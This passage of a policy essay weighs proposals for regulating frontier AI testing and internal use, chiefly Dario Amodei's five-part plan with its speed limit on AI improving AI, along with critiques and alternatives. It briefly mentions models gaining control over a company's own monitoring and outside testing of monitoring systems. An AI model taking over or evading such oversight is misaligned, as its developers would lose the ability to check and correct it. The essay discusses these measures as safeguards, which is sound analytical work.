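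Some products are already regulated before anyone can buy them. The FDA supervises clinical trials, and California required a permit to test self-driving cars long before Waymo could charge for a ride. Both regulators require permission for the testing itself, separate from permission to sell. A similar rule for AI would require companies to get permission before giving a new model certain kinds of internal access, such as an open internet connection or control over the company's own monitoring. Companies would object that this slows down ordinary research, and officials would need considerable expertise to judge the requests.

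### Proposals for a wait or a trigger

The most detailed recent proposal comes from the head of a company that it would regulate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law with five elements, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, describe how they would work:

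1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess a frontier model whenever they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test each model. The government could block a release, or training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give outsiders access roughly like an employee's.
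4. **A speed limit.** Companies would wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without human involvement.
5. **Pacing.** Companies could not train or deploy models past certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

The speed limit creates time for a study, but the outcome does not depend on what the study finds. After the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggests, the company may use the model for research whatever the evaluators have found, even if they have not finished. The second and fifth elements are much closer to triggers. A failed test could lead the government to block a model, and the rules would block a model that showed no safety gain. How well this worked would depend on who measured the gain and whether the law defined it before companies had a model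 waiting.

As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, during which staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. METR and Redwood's researchers needed longer than that, spending three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring. Sixty days would be enough for a test of that kind, but not for finding out how the public uses a model.

Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Their estimate depends on a model of how AI research progresses, but it illustrates why Amodei wants a rule for the whole industry, since other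 companies keep going when one stops.

#### The cost of delay

People who fear delay worry most about China. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the administration's limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 but did not want that kind of process to become "the long-term default".

The concern about losing ground to China is reasonable. According to Parekh, Amodei himself thinks American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, and two 90-day waits add up to six months. The loss would be smaller than that, because researchers could keep using older models during the waits and the speed limit would not stop a company from selling the new one. Amodei would also tighten controls on chip exports to China and on Chinese use of foreign data centers. If those controls failed, the case for a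 long wait would be weaker.

The earlier cases also suggest that a slow agency could turn a short wait into a long one. The study of self-driving cars in Washington, D.C., was years late. A fixed wait avoids this problem because it ends on schedule, but that also makes it a weaker trigger. A compromise would be to end the wait automatically unless evaluators reported a specific danger by the deadline, in which case an official would have a limited time to confirm or dismiss the finding.

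#### Who benefits from the rules

Some critics distrust the proposal because of who is making it. Responding to Amodei's earlier essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, notes that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

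The suspicion fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. A rich company can afford testing and embedded evaluators more easily than a poorer rival that has just reached the frontier. But the speed limit could hurt the leader most if it applies only to models significantly more capable than anything already available, because a company that is catching up will rarely have to wait. If the law instead compares each model with the same company's last one, a smaller rival making rapid progress would have to wait as often as Anthropic. Legislators worried about capture should look closely at which comparison the law uses.

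Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wants decisions to block a model to follow a defined process. That would give the government more power, which worries other critics. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, argues that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including over what a model may say, and the events of June make this argument hard to dismiss.

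The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress give the executive a limited power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. If officials could not justify the restriction in time, it would expire and people would get the model back. That protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but a slow investigation would favor release.

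Zoë Baird (2026), a former Commerce Department adviser, proposes in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that a commission of legislators, former officials, companies and independent experts study AI risk and make its first report within six months. She would also require embedded reviewers and government safety reviews right away, whereas Florida's legislators in 2012 left the technology alone while it was studied. She cites the 9/11 Commission, whose recommendations became law. But that commission was responding to an attack that had killed thousands of people, and it was not asking Congress to restrict a product that more than a billion people use.
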